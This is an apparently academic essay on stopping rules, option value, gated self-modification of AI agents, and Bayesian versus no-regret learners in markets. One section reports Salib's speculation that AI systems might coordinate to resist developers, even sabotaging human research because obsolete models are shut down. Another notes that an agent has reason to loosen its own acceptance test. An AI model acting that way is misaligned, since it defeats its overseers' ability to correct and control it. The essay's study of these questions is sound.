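A firm should accept more errors when it grows fast, and fewer when mistakes do more damage or evidence is plentiful. Suppose it would otherwise grow at 10% a year. If a trial takes a day, the firm gives up 0.026% growth per trial and should test until its chance of error is about 0.7%. If a trial takes a week, it should stop at about 6%. If a trial takes a month, it should stop at around 25%, a figure from the full calculation because the approximation is too rough here. If a rival might act first, the expected loss from each trial is higher, so the firm should stop earlier.

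The firm can also stop much too soon if it considers only the next trial instead of whole sequences of trials. Once one design leads, the next customer can only extend the lead or reduce it, at worst to a tie. One more trial therefore never gives the firm a reason to switch designs, so it never seems worth running. The firm would stop after one customer, with a 45% chance of error, even when daily trials would justify continuing until that chance was under 1%.

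### Waiting before an irreversible step

The loss of 2 units assumes that the firm cannot switch designs. If it could switch cheaply, a wrong choice would cost less and a shorter test would be enough. An agent that can bet a little and adjust as results come in, like the Bayesian Kelly bettor, needs no separate testing period. An agent facing an irreversible choice cannot adjust this way, and economists have calculated the value of keeping such a choice open.

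Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, introduced what economists call option value or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it for a tract of wild land that an owner can develop now or later but can never restore. Let B₀ be the future benefit if the land stays wild and B₁ the future benefit if it does not, both uncertain today. If the owner leaves the land wild for now and learns the benefits before deciding again, it can expect E[max(B₀, B₁)] in the future. If it will learn nothing, it can expect only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The difference is the option value:

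E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

This is the same inequality as in Good's theorem, so option value is never negative. It arises even when the owner cares only about expected money, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, has no resale value, and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. Building now has an expected profit of 20. If the agent will learn the factory's value in a year, it can wait and build only if that value is 180. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of a profit of 80, so the expected profit is 40, or about 36 today at a discount rate of 10%. The agent should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable in expectation.

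The value of waiting here depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the agent could sell the factory for what it cost, it could build at once and sell if the news was bad. If it would learn nothing in the next year, waiting would just postpone the profit of 20. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the agent expects to learn in the meantime.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, analyze a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several viruses, so breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is $0.328 billion, so the owner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development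 exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Waiting can be worthwhile even with these forecasts because the owner can still develop later, and so gives up only the first period's benefits from development.

The argument assumes that the information arrives whether or not the owner develops, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning. This is true of the corn, since botanists study the plant and not the bulldozed site. But a retailer may be able to find out whether a town has customers only by opening a shop there. Since that retailer would learn nothing by waiting, it should open one shop, which it can afford to close, before it commits to fifty.

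### When to give up

An agent that has already started a venture faces a similar question about when to stop. Each period without results is weak evidence against the venture, and the agent has to decide how much of this evidence to accept before quitting. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, models this decision with an idea from the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul. They describe grit as a high "evidential threshold", meaning that a gritty agent needs stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before it changes course.

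In her model, the agent divides *T* periods between a safe option that pays 1 per period and an ambitious one that pays nothing at first. After an unknown number of periods, the ambitious option starts to pay, and its payoff then rises steadily. The agent guesses how steep the rise will be and tries to limit its regret in the worst case, measured as the ratio of what it earns to what it could have earned. Its best plan is to try the ambitious option for

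T − √(2T/a)

periods, where *a* is the guessed slope, and then switch to the safe one for good. Grittier agents guess a higher slope, so they hold out longer.

With 150 periods, an agent that guesses a slope of 1 gives up after about 133, and one that guesses 0.25 gives up after about 115. Suppose the true slope is 1. If the payoff starts at period 100, both agents collect it. If it starts at period 120, the more patient agent earns 450 and the less patient one only about 35. If it never starts, the more patient agent earns about 17 and the less patient one still earns about 35. Waiting longer helps only if the payoff starts after the less patient agent quits and before the more patient one does.

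Even the less patient agent spends more than three quarters of its time on something that may never yield a reward, because it aims to limit worst-case regret, which ignores how likely success is. An agent that maximized expected reward and thought success unlikely would quit much sooner.

Ravichandran also gives the ambitious option a running cost that the agent has to cover as it goes. An agent that guesses a slope of 1 still gives up after 133 periods, but it spends half of them on the safe option to cover this cost, which leaves about 66 for the ambitious one. If a benefactor covers the cost, the agent can spend all 133 periods on the ambitious option, and it earns no less if that option fails. Both agents give up at the same time, but by then the funded agent has collected twice as much evidence about the ambitious option.

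### Checking the checks

Wald's error rates apply only if the agent runs the test correctly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone at the firm has swapped the labels of the two designs. The firm's chance of choosing the wrong design then stays at 1% or more, however many customers it consults. The only remedy is to check the labels, and the firm might make a mistake in doing that too.

Philosophers have found a regress in correcting for one's own reasoning errors. It seems reasonable for an agent to lower its confidence in a conclusion to allow for the chance that it reasoned badly. But working out how much to lower it takes more reasoning, which may also be faulty and need its own adjustment. If every possible error requires an adjustment, the agent never reaches a conclusion. Making a general allowance in advance doesn't solve this, because how a particular piece of reasoning went is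 itself evidence about whether it went wrong. Similarly, a car maker may know its average defect rate, but a car that was on the line when a machine broke is more likely than average to be defective.

One response is that the adjustments usually get smaller, so the agent may stop once they are no longer worth the trouble, even though its conclusion falls short of the ideal. Another is that no such ideal applies, and the agent needs only to meet a suitable benchmark. On this view, once the agent can reasonably judge that its reasoning was good enough, it may disregard the remaining chance of error, and its conclusion is fully justified. The benchmark can be higher for matters of life and death than for trivial ones. Humility means setting the benchmark well, because an agent can distrust itself too much or too little.

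An agent that wants growth will act the same way under both responses, and it can use the break-even rule to decide when to stop checking. Suppose each check of the labels takes a day and catches half of the swaps that earlier checks missed. The first check reduces the chance of a swap from 1% to 0.5%, which saves about 0.01 units, as much as the firm gains from 38 days of growth at 10% a year. Each later check saves half as much as the one before. The sixth saves slightly more than a day's growth, but the seventh saves less, so the firm should stop after six checks and accept the remaining chance of a swap, about one in 6,400.

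This assumes that each check can find what the others missed. An employee who misread the labels once may misread them the same way six times, and then the later checks add almost no evidence. A different person or method would help more than repeating the check.

An agent that has stopped checking can "disregard" the remaining chance of error when it deliberates, but it must still account for that chance when it sets its stakes. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of winning each of a series of independent even-money bets. Its Kelly stake is 99.8% of its resources. If it rounds its confidence up to certainty, it will stake everything each time and have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand bets without ruin.

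## Checking changes to oneself before adopting them

Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself if it reasons perfectly, predicts how each change would affect its later behaviour, and judges the resulting future by its current goals. An agent that judged by its future goals instead could make itself want something trivial and count the result as success. The agent in the proof rejects such a change, as Omohundro's chess robot would, so its later versions serve the original goals as well as the original agent would have.

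No agent in a complicated world reasons perfectly, so it matters how much harm small reasoning errors can cause, and whether the agent can prevent that harm by checking each change to itself before adopting it.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined four ways in which an agent can fall short of perfect rationality:

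- It does not always choose the best action.
- Its goals differ slightly from the correct ones, by which they mean human values.
- Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future too steeply.

In their model, the agent gains between 0 and 1 unit of value per period, and each period's value counts for γ times as much as the previous period's. The most it can obtain is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 units if γ is 0.99. An agent with the first fault makes choices whose total discounted value is up to ε below the best available. If it can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from period *t* onwards can be as large as

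min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose ε is 1, so the agent initially loses at most 1 of the 100 units. The possible loss doubles about every 69 periods and reaches the full 100 after about 460. Cutting the error to a tenth delays that point by only about 230 periods.

At the start, the agent multiplies a loss at period *t* by γ^(t−1). A loss of 100 units 460 periods away therefore counts as about 1 unit today, which is within the agent's margin of error. As a result, the agent may adopt a change now that will wreck it later.

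The other three faults do not grow in this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has wrong goals or beliefs judges every change by the same mistaken standards. It never adopts a change that looks worse by those standards, so its later versions are no more mistaken than the first, and self-modification adds nothing to its loss. That loss can still be very large from the beginning. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the bound on its loss is 99.5 of the 100 units, and the true worst case is at least half of that. If the agent also optimizes even slightly imperfectly, the loss can again grow exponentially.

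These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. An agent that truly cares little about the distant future loses hardly anything by its own standards. But an agent that wants long-run growth cares about period 460 as much as period 1. If it discounts the future at all, it does so because planning that far ahead is too difficult.

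Tětek and colleagues leave open whether the agent could protect itself by remembering that it makes mistakes, but they point out that its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. A useful check therefore has to rely on something other than the judgement that produced the change.

### Declining to improve

An agent could also avoid the danger by not changing itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that many AI systems would have good reason to do this, because a more capable system with different goals threatens an AI creator as much as a human one. Most accounts of AI risk assume instead that a system able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

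Salib offers two reasons why it is hard for an AI to give its successor the same goals. One is that the goals may refer to the system that has them. If an AI that is rewarded for the paperclips it makes builds a better machine that is likewise rewarded for its own, it has created a competitor for steel.

The other reason is that training often produces a goal that only resembles the intended one. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. In a setting with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips may come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover casting and come to value that instead. To prevent this, the AI would have to read its own learned goals, which are spread across billions of parameters. Salib expects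 reading them to be about as hard for the AI as it is for people.

What such a system would do depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system, which means giving it the goals its creator wants it to have. There are six possible orders, which lead to four kinds of behaviour:

- An AI that recognizes the risk first does not improve itself until it can align the result.
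- An AI that can improve itself first, and then recognizes the risk, improves for a while and stops until it has solved alignment.
- An AI that can improve itself first, and solves alignment before it recognizes any risk, never has to stop.
- An AI that solves alignment first improves itself as soon as it is able to.

Salib thinks that recognizing the risk of self-improvement is easiest for an AI, improving itself is harder, and alignment is hardest. To recognize the risk, an AI needs only to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Improving itself also requires advanced machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because a capable system with the right goals is only one of many it might build. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

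One reply is that the agent could make small changes instead of building a whole new successor, keeping a copy of the old version and checking each step. Salib considers one such change, in which the AI runs the same software on faster hardware. He regards this as fairly low-risk, but warns that running much faster might itself give the system new priorities. Small steps also don't limit the total damage. If each of a hundred changes shifts an agent's goals by 1% in the same direction, the goals end up far from where they started.

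Another reply is that developers or rivals may force the change. Developers can train a more capable system regardless of what the current one prefers, and an agent that declines to improve may lose its resources to one that improves. Salib answers that AI systems might resist this pressure better than people do. They could show one another their code or predict what an exact copy would do, and at first only a few of them would need to coordinate. They might even sabotage human research, and they would have a further reason to because developers tend to stop running obsolete models.

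This is the most speculative part of his argument, and he concedes that coordination could break down as people build more such systems. His case is more persuasive for an agent that can keep what it has without changing itself. An agent with strong competitors may lose nearly everything whether or not it changes, so it might accept a considerable risk to keep up. It would then need a way to decide which changes to adopt.

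### Proof as a gate

The strictest check requires a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 for a design he called the Gödel machine. The machine runs its current program while it searches for proofs about possible rewrites. It adopts a rewrite only after proving that switching now is better than keeping its current program and continuing to search for a better one.

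A proof can deal with uncertainty because it can be about expected results in a probabilistic model. But Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that, in practice, it is difficult to find a suitable model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. A machine that requires a proof before each change, but rarely finds one, will avoid bad changes but also miss nearly all the good ones.

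### A margin and a cap

Tests on data are easier to obtain than proofs, but they can mislead an agent that keeps changing itself until it does well on them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose two conditions to prevent this. Their agent learns to classify examples and can change how it learns. It keeps some examples, the validation set, separate from those it trains on, and the gate works as follows:

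1. Before looking at the validation set, fix a family of permitted classifiers with a limited capacity *K*.
2. Calculate a margin of error ε such that, with high probability, every classifier in the family has a measured error rate within ε of its true one.
3. Reject any change that would take the agent outside the family.
4. Adopt any other change only if it lowers the measured error rate by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having.

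The 2ε allows for error in both measurements. The current version's true error rate may be up to ε lower than measured, and the new version's up to ε higher. A change that clears the margin therefore reduces the true error rate by at least τ.

Capacity here is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A classifier with a straight-line boundary has a low capacity, while one that uses polynomials has a higher capacity that rises with each added power of the variable. An agent that keeps adding powers can fit its existing data better each time, so each change may look like an improvement, but eventually it can fit any pattern, including noise. Wang and colleagues prove that without a limit on the capacity the agent can reach by changing itself, no amount of data guarantees good learning in the worst case.

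The margin of error is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the margin fails. If we ignore constants, an agent with a capacity limit K of 10 that accepts a 5% chance of failure needs about 130,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point. If τ is also one point, a change must score at least three points better on the validation examples to pass. As long as the margin holds, a true improvement of less than one point never passes, one of more than five points always does, and anything in between may or may not pass, depending on the sample.

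Because the margin covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same validation set to check any number of changes, but it will not adopt many. If its error rate is 30% and the lowest error rate in the family is 10%, it can adopt at most 20 changes that each reduce its error rate by at least one percentage point.

### A lifetime error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu and colleagues, collects fresh evidence for each change and limits the chance that the agent *ever* adopts one that is not an improvement. A limit on each test separately is not enough for this. If an agent tests 100 useless changes at a 5% error rate, it has a 99.4% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues instead divide a single error budget among all the tests the agent will ever run:

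1. The agent screens possible changes cheaply, selects one, and freezes both the new version and the current one.
2. It reserves part of the budget for the test. One suitable rule gives test number *k* a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they never add up to more than 5%.
3. It compares the two versions on fresh examples and keeps the score of an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction of its wealth on the new version each time.
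4. It adopts the change if the bettor's wealth reaches one divided by the test's share, which is 40 in the first test and 120 in the second.
5. It counts the share as spent even if the change fails.

If the new version is no better, the bets are not favourable, and the chance that the bettor's wealth ever grows to 40 times its starting value is at most one in 40. This limit holds however often the agent checks the bettor's wealth, so the agent can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, as in Wald's sequential test.

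Later tests require more evidence. The bettor has to multiply its wealth by 2,200 in the tenth test and by about 202,000 in the hundredth. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of these multiples, so the two tests need about 2.6 and 4.1 times as much as a test at a constant 5%. An agent that can gather only a limited amount of evidence per test will therefore eventually stop changing. Suppose the evidence from one test can never be more than 1,000 times as likely under a real improvement as under none. A good change is then at most 1,000 times as likely to pass as a useless one. If the error rates of all the tests add up to no more than 5%, the agent can expect to adopt at most 50 changes, however long it runs.

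Both statistical gates fail if the agent can alter them. An agent that gains by adopting more changes has a reason to loosen the test, and a loosened test will pass further loosening. Wu and colleagues keep the test, its data and the record of the budget where the agent cannot change them. Wang and colleagues would also permit changes to the gate if each one provably preserved the capacity limit, but they acknowledge that the mechanism for checking those changes would then need protection too.

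### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a small problem where they could calculate every right answer. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share it got right to within a set tolerance. Each proposed change gave it more or fewer intervals. They ran the program 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run, under four policies. Of the policies that accepted changes, the one with the least testing used only a quick screen of eight comparisons. Two stricter policies followed the screen with a full test, whose allowed error rate was either a constant 5% or a share of a 5% lifetime budget.

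| Policy | Runs with a wrong change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Constant 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full gate prevented the wrong changes but raised the final score by less than two points while using about nine times as many comparisons. Screening alone had already achieved most of the improvement over rejecting everything. The changes it wrongly accepted were harmful, but they probably lowered the score so little because later proposals could reverse them. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, screening alone made no mistakes. All three policies that accepted changes then finished with the same score, so the full gate used three times as many comparisons without improving the result.

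The lifetime budget made a difference in the second experiment, which simulated a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes. The agent adopted a wrong change in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with the constant 5% test. But nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and the agent adopted harmful changes extremely rarely under either policy. It also missed some good changes with the budget. In one of the four settings, it adopted 5.03 good changes per run instead of 5.36 and used 20% more evidence. The agent with the budget finished with a lower score in all four settings, so the less strict test was better for growth.

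Small improvements had little chance of passing. A change that won 55% of its comparisons passed the constant 5% test 29% of the time, and passed less than 5% of the time at the level the budget sets for the tenth test. This was partly because the imaginary bettor staked 20% of its wealth each time, twice the Kelly stake for a 55% chance, so its growth rate was about zero. Even at the Kelly stake, the bettor would need about 1,540 comparisons to multiply its wealth by 2,200, and Wu and colleagues allowed only 512. They calculate that with 512 comparisons, no test at the tenth test's level could have passed the change more than 15% of the time.

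They also tried the gate on an image classifier that was still learning. After the initial training, they trained three copies further at different learning rates, chose the best, and compared it with the original on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Its accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher, so the gate accepted it. They then repeated the procedure from the new version. This time the best copy had scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain in the test, so the gate rejected it. A final check on separate images put its advantage at 0.04 points, so the agent lost almost no accuracy by rejecting it.

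Each test took about half a minute after about 70 minutes of training, so checking added less than 1% to the time. But two decisions are too few to establish an error rate, and a constant 5% test would also have rejected the second change. Wu and colleagues had earlier run experiments on other images and a simulated lunar lander, but they no longer count some of those gains as certified because the error bounds they had plotted did not support them.

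A gate can require far more computation when each comparison is a long task. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this method for an agent that repairs software. The underlying language model stays fixed, but the agent can change its instructions, its step limit and how long it explores before editing. Its gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the improvement. "Anytime-valid" means that this bound, like the bettor's score, accounts for repeated checks of the results. The gate then subtracts an allowance for the way a change can alter the conditions under which the agent is judged.

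Sengupta tested the system on 52 real software problems. An agent using GPT-5.5 solved 34 with most of the system's other mechanisms switched on, compared with 29 for a control without them. The gate for self-edits contributed nothing to this gain because Sengupta had disabled it to save time. Gating took about 90 minutes per round, while everything else took about 7.

In a separate run with only that gate enabled, the agent solved 36 problems, the highest total of all. But the gate accepted no changes, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, which had solved 29. That seven-problem difference is larger than the five-problem gain from the other mechanisms. The run also cannot show whether the gate was blocking bad changes or missing good ones.

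A simpler check in the same system did catch a plausible mistake. About half of the edits that the models proposed in one part of the search could not be applied to the code, mostly because they referred to code that an earlier edit had already replaced. The cause seemed to be plus and minus signs that the models had copied from a list of changes, and a programmer might have added a rule to remove them. The system tested this rule on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it repaired none of them.

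### When a gate pays

Whether a gate helps an agent grow depends on how many of its proposed changes are good, how much the changes matter, and how long testing takes. Suppose each good change adds 5% to an agent's resources and each bad one costs 2%. The gate passes 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. If a fraction *s* of proposals are good, the growth rate per proposal is

s ln 1.05 + (1 − s) ln 0.98

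if the agent adopts everything, and

0.80 × s ln 1.05 + 0.05 × (1 − s) ln 0.98

if it uses the gate. This gives the following growth per proposal:

| Good proposals | Adopt everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.33% | 0.30% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 1.10% |
| 50% | 1.43% | 1.90% |
| 80% | 3.50% | 3.10% |

If only one proposal in ten is good, an agent that adopts everything has about 26% of its resources left after 100 proposals, while an agent that uses the gate has about 35% more than it started with. More than a third of the changes that the gated agent adopts are bad, because the gate lets through 5% of bad proposals and these are nine times as common as good ones. The agent still grows because it gains more from the good changes than it loses from the bad ones.

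A stricter gate might not help. Suppose it passes half of the good changes and only 0.5% of the bad ones. If one proposal in ten is good, growth falls from 0.30% to 0.23% per proposal, although almost every change the agent adopts is good. Once more than about two thirds of proposals are good, even the original gate lowers growth compared with having no gate, because the good changes it blocks would have gained more than the bad ones would have lost.

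These figures assume that testing takes no time. When half the proposals are good, the gate gives 1.33 times as much growth per proposal as adopting everything, so it is worthwhile only if each proposal takes less than about 1.33 times as long with the gate as without it. The test of the image classifier, which added less than 1% to the time, would easily meet this condition, but Sengupta's gate, which lengthened a seven-minute round to about 97 minutes, would not. If only one proposal in ten is good, even a slow gate is better than adopting everything, because the agent grows slowly with the gate and shrinks without it.

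More severe mistakes justify slower gates. Suppose half the proposals are good, but one bad change in a hundred destroys 90% of the agent's resources instead of 2%. Adopting everything now yields growth of 0.29% per proposal, while the gate still yields 1.84%, so the gate is worth using even if it slows the agent by a factor of six.

If that one bad change in a hundred is fatal, a constant error rate is no longer enough. An agent that adopts everything has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 proposals. The gate raises this to about 78%, but the chance keeps falling as the agent tests more changes. A lifetime budget of 5% keeps the chance of survival at 95% or more, however many changes the agent considers, provided that fatal changes also score worse in the test. This condition matters because the test of Wu and colleagues measures average performance, and a change that usually helps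 but occasionally destroys the agent could pass it. An agent that can tell which changes might be fatal could reserve the lifetime budget for those, test them for rare disasters as well as average results, and use a gate that needs less testing for the rest.

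## Fast learners against robust learners

An agent that corrects itself slowly may eventually reach the right answer but still lose nearly all its resources to a rival that reached it sooner. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, worked out when this happens by comparing Bayesian learners with no-regret learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability between them as evidence arrives. A no-regret learner does not assume that any listed hypothesis is true, yet its average shortfall per period relative to the best fixed strategy falls to zero. The Bayesian learns faster if its list contains the truth, but is less safe than the no-regret learner if it does not.

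### The market

In each period of their market, one of a fixed number of states occurs, such as heads or tails. The probabilities stay the same from period to period, but the agents may not know them. For each state there is an asset that pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Every agent divides all its wealth among these assets, and the price of each asset is the total amount the agents put into it.

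Suppose two agents have 0.5 each. One puts 70% of its wealth on heads and the other puts 60%, so the heads asset costs 0.65. If heads comes up, the first agent ends with 0.5 × 0.70/0.65, or 0.538, and the second with 0.462. The ratio of their wealth is 7 to 6, the same as the ratio of the fractions they put on heads, because the price cancels out. An agent therefore maximizes its growth rate by dividing its wealth in proportion to the probabilities it believes, whatever the prices are.

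### Regret and survival

Each period multiplies the ratio of two agents' wealth by the ratio of the fractions they put on the state that occurred. Let U be the sum, over all periods so far, of the logarithm of the fraction an agent put on that state. For agents A and B, taking logarithms gives

ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = U(A) − U(B) + constant,

where the constant is the logarithm of the ratio they started with. Now let U* be the highest sum that any fixed division of wealth would have achieved, chosen with hindsight. An agent's regret R is U* − U. Since U* is the same for both agents, it drops out:

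ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = R(B) − R(A) + constant.

This holds for every history and after any number of periods, so an agent's regret determines its wealth relative to each rival.

The earlier coin bettors, who put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.7, illustrate the identity. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the first had no regret, because a 60/40 split was the best in hindsight, and the second had a regret of 2.26. The first was therefore about 9.6 (e^2.26) times as rich. If 65 tosses had come up heads, the regrets would have been 0.53 and 0.58, and the bettors would have been almost equally rich.

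Even an agent that knows the true probabilities has some regret, because a strategy chosen with hindsight can also fit chance variation in the outcomes. Easley and colleagues show that this regret averages about (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states. For a coin it is about half a unit, however long the betting goes on.

An agent survives if its share of total wealth stays above some positive level forever, and vanishes if its share falls to zero. By the identity, an agent survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. An agent can therefore meet the usual standard for a no-regret learner, which is that average regret per period falls to zero, and still vanish. Suppose one learner's regret after *T* periods is ln *T* and another's is half of that. Both averages fall to zero, but the second learner has √*T* times as much wealth as the first, or about a thousand times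 as much after a million periods.

### The cost of a list of hypotheses

A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses acts as if it had divided its wealth among imaginary bettors, one for each hypothesis, and never moved money between them. If it gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of 10%, it always has at least a tenth of the wealth it would have had by knowing the truth from the start. Its regret therefore exceeds that of an agent that knows the probabilities by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, the difference is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. The agent incurs this loss once, mostly early on, and its regret stays bounded.

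A market can learn in the same way even if none of its agents does. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) simulated 100 bettors with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, spread at random between 0 and 1. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the probabilities that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would have reached from the same results. Blume and Easley (2006) write in *The Market Organism* that "The market is a Bayesian learner." *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives the same equivalence for a population of lineages whose behaviour never changes, where selection does the updating.

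A Bayesian with the truth on its list has bounded regret, so it drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing, even if only logarithmically. Easley and colleagues simulated this with two agents that considered the probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. The Bayesian took over the market from an agent using UCB, a standard no-regret method that bets on one hypothesis at a time and chooses the one with the most optimistic estimate of its payoff.

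They also simulated two Bayesians, one with the same three hypotheses and one that also included 0.5. Both survived, but the second gave the truth a prior probability of a quarter instead of a third, so in the long run it has three quarters as much wealth as the first, or about 43% of the total. Including an unnecessary hypothesis therefore did fairly little harm.

### The cost of an open mind

An agent may have no good reason to consider only a few probabilities. If it instead allows for every probability from 0 to 1, what it loses by having to learn keeps growing with the number of rounds, though slowly.

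To see why, suppose the agent will bet on a coin for *T* rounds and lists √T equally spaced probabilities, or 100 for 10,000 rounds. The loss from using the list is at most ln 100, or 4.6, and the nearest entry is within about half a percentage point of the truth. For a nearly fair coin, an error of that size adds a loss of at most about 0.00005 a round, or 0.5 in total. A much finer list would increase the initial loss and reduce the later loss very little, while a much coarser one would leave larger errors. The main loss is therefore ln √T, or half the logarithm of *T*.

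Clarke and Barron proved in 1990 that, in general, an agent learning *d* unknown quantities has an expected loss of about (d/2) ln T plus a constant. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) gives the best achievable loss as (d/2) ln(T/2πe) plus a term that depends on the range of possibilities the agent allows for.

Compare this with the cost of a fixed belief that is slightly wrong. An agent that always bets as if a fair coin had a 0.55 chance of heads loses D(0.5‖0.55), or about 0.005, per round. An agent that learns the probability loses about ½ ln T in total. If we drop the constants, the learner takes the lead when 0.005*T* exceeds ½ ln T, which happens after roughly 640 rounds. A smaller error takes much longer to matter:

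| Fixed belief about a fair coin | Loss per round | Rounds until the learner leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | about 120 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | about 640 |
| 0.52 | 0.0008 | about 5,400 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | about 25,000 |

The constants favour the learner somewhat. If it starts out regarding all probabilities as equally likely, its expected loss is about ½ ln T − 0.73, and it overtakes the agent that believes 0.55 after about 470 rounds. The learner is furthest behind after about 100 rounds, when the agent with the fixed belief typically has about three times as much wealth. An agent that expects the game to end by then does better with a fixed belief that is five percentage points off than by learning from scratch.

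Each additional unknown quantity an agent has to learn reduces its resources further. An agent that allows for a coin's chance of heads to depend on the previous toss has to learn two probabilities, one for tosses after heads and one for tosses after tails. If the coin is fair and its tosses are independent, this agent typically has about an eighth of the simpler learner's resources after 1,000 tosses, and about one seventy-fifth after 100,000. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when Bayesians whose hypotheses include the truth compete in a market, those with fewer unknown quantities to learn drive out the rest, other things being equal.

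But the simpler learner can easily be wrong. If the coin repeats its last result 55% of the time, half of all tosses still come up heads, so the simpler learner ends up betting as if the coin were fair. It loses about 0.005 a round forever, and the agent that allowed for memory overtakes it after about 300 tosses.

A no-regret learner can be similar to a Bayesian with an open mind. Easley and colleagues point out that exponential weights, a classical no-regret method, can place exactly the same bets as a Bayesian that starts with equal probability on every possible distribution. Such a Bayesian therefore has a guarantee that does not depend on its own assumptions. Even if an adversary chooses the states and there are no fixed probabilities to learn, its regret is at most about *d* ln T, twice the regret from learning in a stable world.

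The advantage of a finite list is also limited, because the truth has to be exactly one of the entries. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) describes the statistician Philip Dawid's result that an open-minded Bayesian is almost surely an optimal forecaster for almost every true probability. The exceptions have zero probability under the open-minded agent's prior, and an agent with a finite list can win in the long run only on these exceptions. They do occur, since a coin or die may really be fair, but the probability that a product will sell is unlikely to be exactly 0.7.

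### When the truth is not on the list

A prior is misspecified if it does not include the true hypothesis. A Bayesian with such a prior becomes certain of whichever included hypothesis is closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, and from then on loses a fixed amount every period. Any no-regret learner eventually drives the Bayesian out, however small the error.

It can take a long time. Let ε be the error in the agent's final belief, measured as the largest difference between the probability it gives to any event and the true one. The agent loses at least 2ε² per period, so it can stay ahead only until this loss adds up to more than its rival's regret. Easley and colleagues derive upper limits on how long a Bayesian with the wrong list can expect to hold more than half the wealth:

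| Growth of the rival's regret | Upper limit in proportion to | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| None (a Bayesian with the truth on its list) | 1/ε² | 4 times as long |
| ln T | 1/ε³ | 8 times as long |
| √T | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as long |

When the fixed belief is off by five percentage points, a rival with a regret of √T takes about 40,000 periods to catch up, while the learner in the coin example takes about 640. Reducing the error from ten points to one in the coin example makes the fixed belief last about 220 times as long, well below the limit of 1,000 times for logarithmic regret.

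An agent can also use this reasoning to decide whether its list of hypotheses is good enough. To stay level with the coin learner for 10,000 rounds, it needs a hypothesis within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For a million rounds, it needs one within about 0.2 points. If it expects to stop long before then, a rougher list is enough.

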